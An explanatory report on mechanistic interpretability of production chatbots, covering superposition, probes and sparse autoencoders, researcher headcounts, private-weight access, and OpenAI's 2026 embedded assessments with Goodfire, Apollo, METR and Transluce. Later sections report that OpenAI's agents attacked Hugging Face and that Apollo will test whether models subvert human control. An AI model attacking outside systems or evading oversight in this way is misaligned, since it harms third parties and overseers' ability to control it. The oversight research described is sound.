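# The state of mechanistic interpretability research on production chatbots

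## What it means to look inside a chatbot

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal components and how they interact. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training process adjusts over many examples. Commercial chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures the network learns and almost never understand them, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field.

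*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The programmer has every byte of the program but does not know what the bytes are for, and researchers with full access to a model are in much the same position.

### From a prompt to the next word

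Most current chatbots use a network design called the transformer. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the system first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table learned during training. The list has perhaps a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues call the running version of this list the residual stream, because each later step adds its result to the list instead of replacing it.

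The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. Without it, the list at the word "is" would hold information about "is" and nothing else, and the model could do no better than guess whichever word most often follows "is". An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. For position *i*, a head computes a weight A*ᵢⱼ* for every position *j* up to and including *i*, with the weights adding up to one, and then adds this quantity to the list at *i*:

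h*ᵢ* = W_O · Σ*ⱼ* A*ᵢⱼ* · W_V · x*ⱼ*

Here x*ⱼ* is the list at position *j*, and W_V and W_O are tables of parameters. The weights A determine where the information comes from, and W_V and W_O determine which part of it the head copies and in what form. So a head with a large weight on "France" can carry information about the country to the position of "is".

The other part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the list by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero (a "rectified linear unit", or ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the list. Researchers also call any number, or list of numbers, that a network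 computes internally while processing an input an "activation". Activations differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

After the last layer, the list at the final position is a sum of everything that the model has computed there:

x_final = x_start + Σ (attention output + MLP output), over all layers

One more table of parameters turns this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should rank near the top. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of runs.

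### Why access is not explanation

Anyone who holds the parameters can inspect every number in this process, and has a kind of access to the model that no biologist has to a brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

The recordings are hard to interpret one neuron at a time. In a small language model that Anthropic examined, one neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a well-known vision network, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare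 in large language models.

The residual stream is even harder to read, because its individual entries have no special significance. One could rotate the whole list, adjust every table of parameters that uses it to match, and get a model with different numbers inside but identical outputs. The stream is also crowded, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. By the 2021 paper's count, the neurons that have added to the stream by the midpoint of a 50-layer model outnumber its entries by about a hundred to one.

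Even a small network may use an unfamiliar procedure. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only after reverse-engineering the network.

### More concepts than neurons

The feature may be a better unit of analysis than the single neuron. A feature is a direction or component in the activations that appears to stand for one concept, and a direction is a fixed proportion among several numbers. The classic example comes from older work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Bereska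 and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require that a feature not decompose into simpler independent factors, while Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to one.

Features as directions suggest an explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Three numbers are enough to show how. Suppose a network must store four concepts in them and gives each concept a pattern:

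cat (1, 1, 1); chair (1, −1, −1); bread (−1, 1, −1); rain (−1, −1, 1)

Storing a concept means adding its pattern to the list. Reading a concept back means multiplying the three stored numbers by the concept's pattern, entry by entry, adding up the products, dividing by three, and counting any negative result as zero.

| Concepts present | Stored numbers | Reads as cat | Reads as chair | Reads as bread | Reads as rain |
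|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat, chair | (2, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| cat, chair, bread | (1, 1, −1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| all four | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because the other three patterns each overlap with it by −1/3 and the cut-off at zero removes that overlap. When two concepts are present, each reads too weak, and when all four are present, their patterns cancel and the list looks the same as it does for an empty input. This loss is called interference. The example also has polysemantic units. The first number, for instance, is positive for both cat and chair, so nobody could tell from that number alone which was present.

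Storing extra concepts in overlapping directions is worthwhile when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this by training a toy network and observing how it arranged the concepts. The network compresses a list x of concept strengths into a shorter list h = Wx and rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The four-concept example is the same network with b set to zero and each pattern scaled to length one. With twenty concepts, five numbers to hold them and concepts that were nearly always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the concepts rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never stored extra concepts.

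They also measured what share of a dimension each concept receives:

D*ᵢ* = ‖W*ᵢ*‖² / Σ*ⱼ* (Ŵ*ᵢ* · W*ⱼ*)²

W*ᵢ* is the pattern for concept *i*, and Ŵ*ᵢ* is that pattern scaled to length one. For the four concepts above, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 3 × 1/9), or three quarters of a dimension per concept. The four patterns are the corners of a tetrahedron. Trained networks did form tetrahedra, as well as triangles (two thirds of a dimension per concept) and pairs of exactly opposite patterns (one half). Opposite pairs would fit six concepts into three numbers, but the two concepts in a pair would cancel whenever both were present at equal strength.

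The number of almost perpendicular directions available in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small research model into more than 4,000 features. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

All this makes superposition in commercial models plausible but does not prove it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. Polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. Bereska and Gavves suggest that features might lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, even where there is room for all of them, or that noise during training might spread one feature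 over several neurons. Researchers have since disagreed again about how tangled real networks are. If the hypothesis holds, interference is a problem for researchers as well as for the network. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes it as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one particular output to explaining the whole model.

### Probes, steering and circuits

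A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with three neurons, in which the average activations over many texts about cats, say [0.8, 0, 0.35], serve as the cat direction. A new text's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] score 0.665, which suggests the text is about cats, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores only 0.035, which suggests it is not. The probe's accuracy depends on the texts used to build it. If cats as pets and cats in zoology lie along different directions, a probe built from texts about pets will miss some of the zoology texts.

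Steering means changing activations during a run to test what a feature causes. The simplest way is to add the feature's direction to the residual stream and see how the answers change. A related technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Researchers might run the prompt about France again but insert activations from "The capital of Italy is" at one point in the network. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that point carries information about which country the prompt names. The test can't detect information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

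A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task. The best-known example lets a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B A, an attention head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this record to find the token that followed the first A and copies it, so the model predicts B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected, since the induction head depends on the earlier head's output.

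### Three grades of evidence

Claims about a model's internals rest on evidence of varying strength. The weakest evidence is correlation, where a feature is active when a concept is present. Intervention is stronger because it shows that changing the feature changes the output. The most demanding standard is prediction, which requires understanding the mechanism well enough to predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

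The difference is easiest to see with refusal, the behaviour in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, uses this example. If a probe on one layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse, refusal can be read from that layer. The model may still not use the information there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If researchers then alter the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have found a cause under the conditions they tested. They still cannot say that it is the only mechanism behind refusal, or that it will hold up against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards.

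Joshi and colleagues take their scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and its top rung differs from the one used here. Pearl's highest rung is a counterfactual about a single case, such as which change would have produced a refusal to a particular prompt. The answer applies to one run of the model and does not extend to other prompts without an account of the mechanism, so prediction in the sense used here requires more.

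Many results have looked sound at one grade and failed at the next. Joshi and colleagues cite accurate probes whose directions did not reliably steer the model, and circuits whose removal suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts but which were brittle on others. Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit can closely match a model's average performance on a task but poorly approximate its behaviour on individual examples. Written descriptions of features also deserve some suspicion, because automated scoring, which checks whether a description predicts when a feature is active, can give high scores to random structure.

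Interpretability research has succeeded at prediction mostly in small or simple cases. Researchers tested their understanding of the curve-detecting neurons in a vision network by replacing them with handmade substitutes. Others proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, but with great difficulty.

Researchers also disagree about how much of this counts as "mechanistic". Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the term. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes inside the network, while the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The two cultural uses refer either to work by the community that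 grew up around Olah's research and AI safety, or to all interpretability research. A linear probe with no supporting intervention is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one.

### Research models and production models

A production model is one that the public or paying customers use, while a research model is one built only for study. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and examine. Both production and research models can be open-weight. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, is open-weight and has powered a public chatbot.

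Much of the basic theory comes from models much simpler than production chatbots. The 2021 transformer paper studied networks with at most two layers and no MLP neurons, partly because its researchers had much less success understanding MLPs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model should hold in another. Models can differ in architecture, size, training data, and the random values from which training started, and each of these can affect which mechanisms form.

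Trott tested a case in which findings from different models should readily agree. He looked for heads that direct attention to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of open research models. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts for each size and the same training data throughout. The heads emerged at nearly the same stage in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation over training. Larger models developed such heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' location in the network was much less consistent. A claim that such heads exist and form early may therefore transfer to another model even when a claim about a particular head in a particular layer does not. The evidence is correlational, since Trott measured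 where the heads direct attention but not what happens without them. The function is also about as simple as any that a language model performs.

Chatbots add a further complication because developers train them on conversations after the initial training on general text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on activations from general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on activations from chat-formatted text had one.

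## How many people do this work, and who has access to the models

There is no census of interpretability researchers. The closest is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In September 2025 he estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), compared with about 300 in his count for 2022. The number of individuals is probably higher, because two half-time workers count as one FTE. He counted another 500 FTEs in policy, governance and advocacy.

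### A count built from guesses

McAleese listed the technical safety organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each, making what he calls "an intuitive guess" from its team page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced. His estimates for organisations still active in 2025 add up to 604 staff. He put each organisation in a single category, and ten are in interpretability.

| Organisation | Estimated FTEs, 2025 |
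|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's university group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's university group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| Total | 122 |

The total of 122 is a fifth of the 604, but it is rough because McAleese put each organisation in only one category. He put all 40 people he counted at Anthropic under interpretability, although some of the company's safety researchers work on other problems. He put Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous safety research and OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety. The 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went under evaluations, which are tests of what models can and will do. Some of those 95 people work on interpretability. McAleese mentions Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in explaining whom he meant to include,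 but he gives no separate figure for it.

Readers of the analysis found other gaps. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had grown to more than 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with the 10 McAleese had listed. The researcher also said that many academics do safety research outside any organisation that uses the label, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. McAleese accepted that large laboratories might also have many employees who work on safety only some of the time, who could add significantly to the effective total.

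Another reader suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's latest count, because his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones. His figure for 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. If each new count includes previously missed people who had already been working for years, the latest one is presumably missing people too.

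McAleese also attributed part of the change to a difference between his models. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. The 2025 model uses the current size for every year an organisation has existed, so it counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind as early as 2010. This raises the early figures even if nobody has identified more staff, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they first appear.

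The rate of growth is uncertain for the same reason. McAleese's fitted curve rises by 21% a year, but a model that counts too many people in the early years makes growth look slower than it was. The jump from 300 to 600 overstates growth, because some of it comes from the 2025 list covering more organisations and not from hiring. An earlier version of the table also listed Apart Research twice by mistake, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The current version lists it once, with 30.

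Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which traced the steps behind particular answers, lists 27 authors. This is consistent with the figure of 40 for the company's team, since the list leaves out colleagues who were working on other projects. But 27 is only a rough lower bound, because some authors may have contributed only briefly or have left since.

### From a headcount to a share

These figures give a low estimate of 94 FTE interpretability researchers and a high estimate of 308. The low estimate uses the 27 authors in place of Anthropic's 40 and leaves out Transluce, because much of its work is testing how models behave. The high estimate starts from 122 and adds a third (an assumed share) of the 95 staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK institute, which makes 154. It then doubles that to allow for the largest undercount that McAleese's reader suggested.

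The share this represents depends on the comparison group. The next table uses McAleese's total for safety researchers and doubles it in the high case, because an undercount would presumably affect the rest of the field too. The totals for machine-learning researchers, 50,000 and 200,000, are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Comparison group | Low share | High share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | 94 of 604 (16%) | 308 of 1,208 (25%) |
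| Machine-learning researchers | 94 of 200,000 (0.05%) | 308 of 50,000 (0.6%) |

Interpretability is a large part of safety research but a very small part of machine learning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a guide for newcomers that 99% of machine-learning researchers neglect the field. He admitted to a strong bias in its favour and cited no count, so the figure is an impression, though not an implausible one. For it to be exactly right, the world would need to have 9,400 machine-learning researchers on the low estimate of the number working on interpretability, or about 31,000 on the high one. If there are more, the share neglecting the field is above 99%. On the other hand, these estimates are in FTEs, which understate how many people do some interpretability work, because someone who spends one day a week on it counts as only a fifth of an FTE.

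An interpretability team of forty people would make up 2% of a company with 2,000 employees and less than 1% of one with 5,000. Many employees of a large AI company do no research, so the percentage depends on the size of the sales and operations departments as well as on the priority the company gives to interpretability.

The share of conference papers can't be used as the share of researchers either, because the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, with 27 authors, counts as one paper, the same as a project by two students. The share of papers would also depend on whether the count includes those that only train a linear probe, which takes far less effort than tracing a circuit.

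### Private weights

Most of the people in these estimates cannot look inside Claude, ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, because the developers keep the parameters, or weights, on servers they control. Customers send and receive text, but they do not ordinarily get the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

Black-box methods need only a model's inputs and written outputs, while white-box methods inspect its internals. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need recorded activations. Steering and activation patching also need the ability to change activations. To find out when a behaviour formed, researchers also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved at intervals during training.

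The number of people who can use white-box methods on a closed production model is therefore close to the number of interpretability researchers its developer employs. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 85 safety researchers of all kinds. Doubling this to allow for an undercount gives an upper estimate of 170, and the Claude 3.5 Haiku study puts the minimum at about 27. The true number is probably in the lower half of that range, because McAleese classed the safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI under other kinds of research.

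Private weights also make results hard to check. If Anthropic reports that a feature in Claude causes some behaviour, an outside researcher can look for a similar feature in another model but cannot repeat the experiment on Claude. The result from the other model would neither confirm nor refute the claim. The three grades of evidence also apply to closed models, but usually only the developer can supply the two stronger grades.

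### Open-weight substitutes and shared tools

Researchers usually get around this problem by studying open-weight models. Students can afford to do this. Nanda tells newcomers that they need only modest computing power, and some services let researchers run experiments remotely on models as large as the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. When the open-weight model is itself a production model, as DeepSeek-R1 has been, the results apply directly to a chatbot that people use. Otherwise, they apply to Claude or ChatGPT only if the same mechanism exists there. Trott's results on attention heads offer some support for that, but only in a very simple case.

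Developers can also share their methods while keeping their weights private. In May 2025 Anthropic announced free software for making attribution graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). These diagrams show which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular output. On the website Neuronpedia, users can generate a graph for a prompt, label its parts and share it. They can also change a feature's value and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

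The software works on open-weight models. Anthropic's examples used Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, which have roughly two billion and one billion parameters, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Anthropic had used the tools to study how these small models reason in several steps and represent different languages. Outsiders can use the release to learn the method, look for flaws in it and find new circuits, but they can't run the method on Claude, so they still have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it finds there. Even for the small models, the graphs reveal the steps only "partially", according to Anthropic.

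A few people produced the software. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who held fellowships at Anthropic, wrote the library with two mentors from the company. Decode Research, listed with two staff in McAleese's table, added it to Neuronpedia. The Gemma graphs rely on components from Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind project that had already broken down the activations of Gemma models into features.

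### Goodfire

Private investors have begun to fund interpretability too. Goodfire, a start-up founded in 2024, is the largest organisation after Anthropic in the interpretability part of McAleese's list. In February 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article summarises reporting by the American technology publication The Information.

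OpenAI later tried to buy Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations in the summer of 2026 between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to IT之家's account of the story, unnamed sources said a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

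The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Cammarata's research relates to how tangled neural networks are.

The reported offer shows that a leading developer wanted interpretability badly enough to consider paying billions for it. It is weak evidence that the methods work, because a company in a security crisis may pay for a small chance of an explanation. Money alone also does not give an outside company access to a closed model. Goodfire needed an agreement with a developer, and it reached one with OpenAI in November 2026.

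### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The agreement was one of four. On 16 November OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would begin assessments with Goodfire and with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three research organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman then promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, as Boise State Public Radio reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact between the American government and AI companies.

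OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible. The terms differ a good deal between assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
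|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, results of training runs, monitoring records |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
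| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | Internal models and systems, including signals from inside the model during training |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend.

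For interpretability, the last row matters most. Apollo, METR and Transluce will see far more than any customer does, but the published terms mainly cover transcripts, written reasoning, training records and the answers of unfinished models, all of which a person can read. Apollo will be able to query checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and METR will be able to sample from them. Both can learn a great deal about a model this way without examining its activations. Only Goodfire's task is plainly white-box work. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to analyse what OpenAI's models compute during training, and they hope to catch problems that ordinary monitoring would miss. The agreements bring in four organisations but may add only one small team to the people who can do mechanistic interpretability on OpenAI's models.

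Goodfire's independence is also the least clear. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms at length on his blog, thezvi. They name OpenAI's own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since they promise "deep access" without defining it. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also holds a stake in Goodfire, which OpenAI had tried to buy a few months earlier. Goodfire's findings may still be correct, but they are harder to treat as an outside check, especially if nobody else can examine the same activations.

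Apollo and Transluce have published more about their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News, the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

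Transluce's work is shorter, a six-week pilot that was to start in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's. At least one of the models Transluce will study is for internal use only. OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment, but Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can use some of its own tools and may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

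Both assessors control their own conclusions but not all of their evidence. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a finding. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

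Transluce has a similar arrangement for redactions, but it may publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes. Public readers will know that evidence is missing, and perhaps how much it mattered, but they will not be able to judge it for themselves.

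METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in October, but the agreed assessment covers one training run, a scope that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is "less expansive". Within that run, METR may set its own priorities and choose its own experiments. METR had also written that outside researchers would ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including to training code. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

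Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

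Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. Their dismissal gives them a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know how such arrangements operate. Mother Jones discloses that it also has an interest, because its parent company has sued OpenAI.

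OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. The critics are right that the published terms don't give assessors the same access as employees, but they do give them much more than outside researchers get through a chatbot's public interface. The terms are also more specific than a promise of "employee-like access", so outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps to them.

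### Whether more staff would mean faster progress

Few people work in the field, and some evidence suggests that hiring more would speed it up. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools, it also published attribution graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed and invited others to study them. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. More investigators, or more days, would presumably have helped. Training new people need not take long. Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics before they start small research projects.

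Historical team sizes vary so widely that they can support almost any view of how many people a problem needs. A contributor to the discussion of McAleese's analysis listed several technical efforts, including the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major problem. The same list has about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme and one, Newton, for the law of gravitation. The figures came from ChatGPT with web search.

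The genome and vaccine projects also had a clear goal. Geneticists knew what a complete sequence would look like and could divide the work among some 20 centres. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. If sparse autoencoders turn out to give a misleading picture of a network, having more people train them would only produce more misleading results. More researchers could still help if they tried different approaches, but headcount does not measure how varied their approaches are.

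McAleese's totals doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least on paper, but there is no agreed way to measure how much progress came with that growth. Counting features or papers doesn't show how much better anyone can predict what a chatbot will do. Safety research may also be falling behind capabilities research, even if it is growing quickly. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If that number grew by 35% a year and safety staff grew by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall by about a tenth each year. Both growth rates are rough.

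For production chatbots, access may matter more than the number of researchers. Nobody has measured how much of the work of understanding a closed model requires its private weights, but suppose half does, and outside researchers can do the other half on open-weight substitutes. If the halves are done one after the other, and twice as many outsiders finish their half in half the time, the whole would take three quarters as long. Adding more outsiders could never cut the total time by more than half, because the developer's own staff would still have to do the rest. Transluce may provide some evidence of how much access matters, since it has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

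## Sorting activations into features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May and June 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on its production model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one on its own, GPT-4. Earlier work had mostly used small models, such as the one with the 512-neuron layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one.

### From activations to a dictionary

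Researchers begin by running the model on a large body of text and recording its activations at one point, such as the residual stream halfway through the network. Each token gives one list of numbers, x. The sparse autoencoder is a separate network with two layers. Its first layer, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary, which has far more features than x has entries:

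f*ᵢ* = ReLU(e*ᵢ* · x + b*ᵢ*)

Here e*ᵢ* is the list of encoder weights for feature *i*, and b*ᵢ* is a constant called a bias. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions d*ᵢ*, each multiplied by its activation:

x̂ = b + Σ*ᵢ* f*ᵢ* · d*ᵢ*

Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce this loss, averaged over many tokens:

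L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* f*ᵢ* · ‖d*ᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and no single feature would need to represent anything. The penalty includes the factor ‖d*ᵢ*‖, the length of a feature's direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

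A made-up example has an activation of only two numbers, (3, 4), and a dictionary of three features. The decoder's constant b is zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Bias | Total for (3, 4) | Activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| San Francisco | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (2, 2) | −10 | 4 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only the last feature is active. Multiplying its direction by 4 gives (2.4, 3.2), and the squared differences from (3, 4) add up to 1. If λ is 2, the penalty is 8 and the loss is 9. The other two features could rebuild the list exactly with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 14. The lowest loss they could reach is 12, with activations of 2 and 3. Training therefore favours one specific feature over two general ones, as long as the Golden Gate Bridge comes up often enough to justify including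 that feature in the dictionary.

### Penalty or quota

The example also shows a flaw in the penalty. An activation of 5 would rebuild (3, 4) exactly, but it would raise the loss from 9 to 10, so training settles on a value that is too low, an effect called shrinkage. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used an L1 penalty in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Claude 3 Sonnet study, and believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders.

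OpenAI avoided the problem by setting a quota. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the *k* largest feature activations for each token and set the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W(x − b)), L = ‖x − x̂‖²

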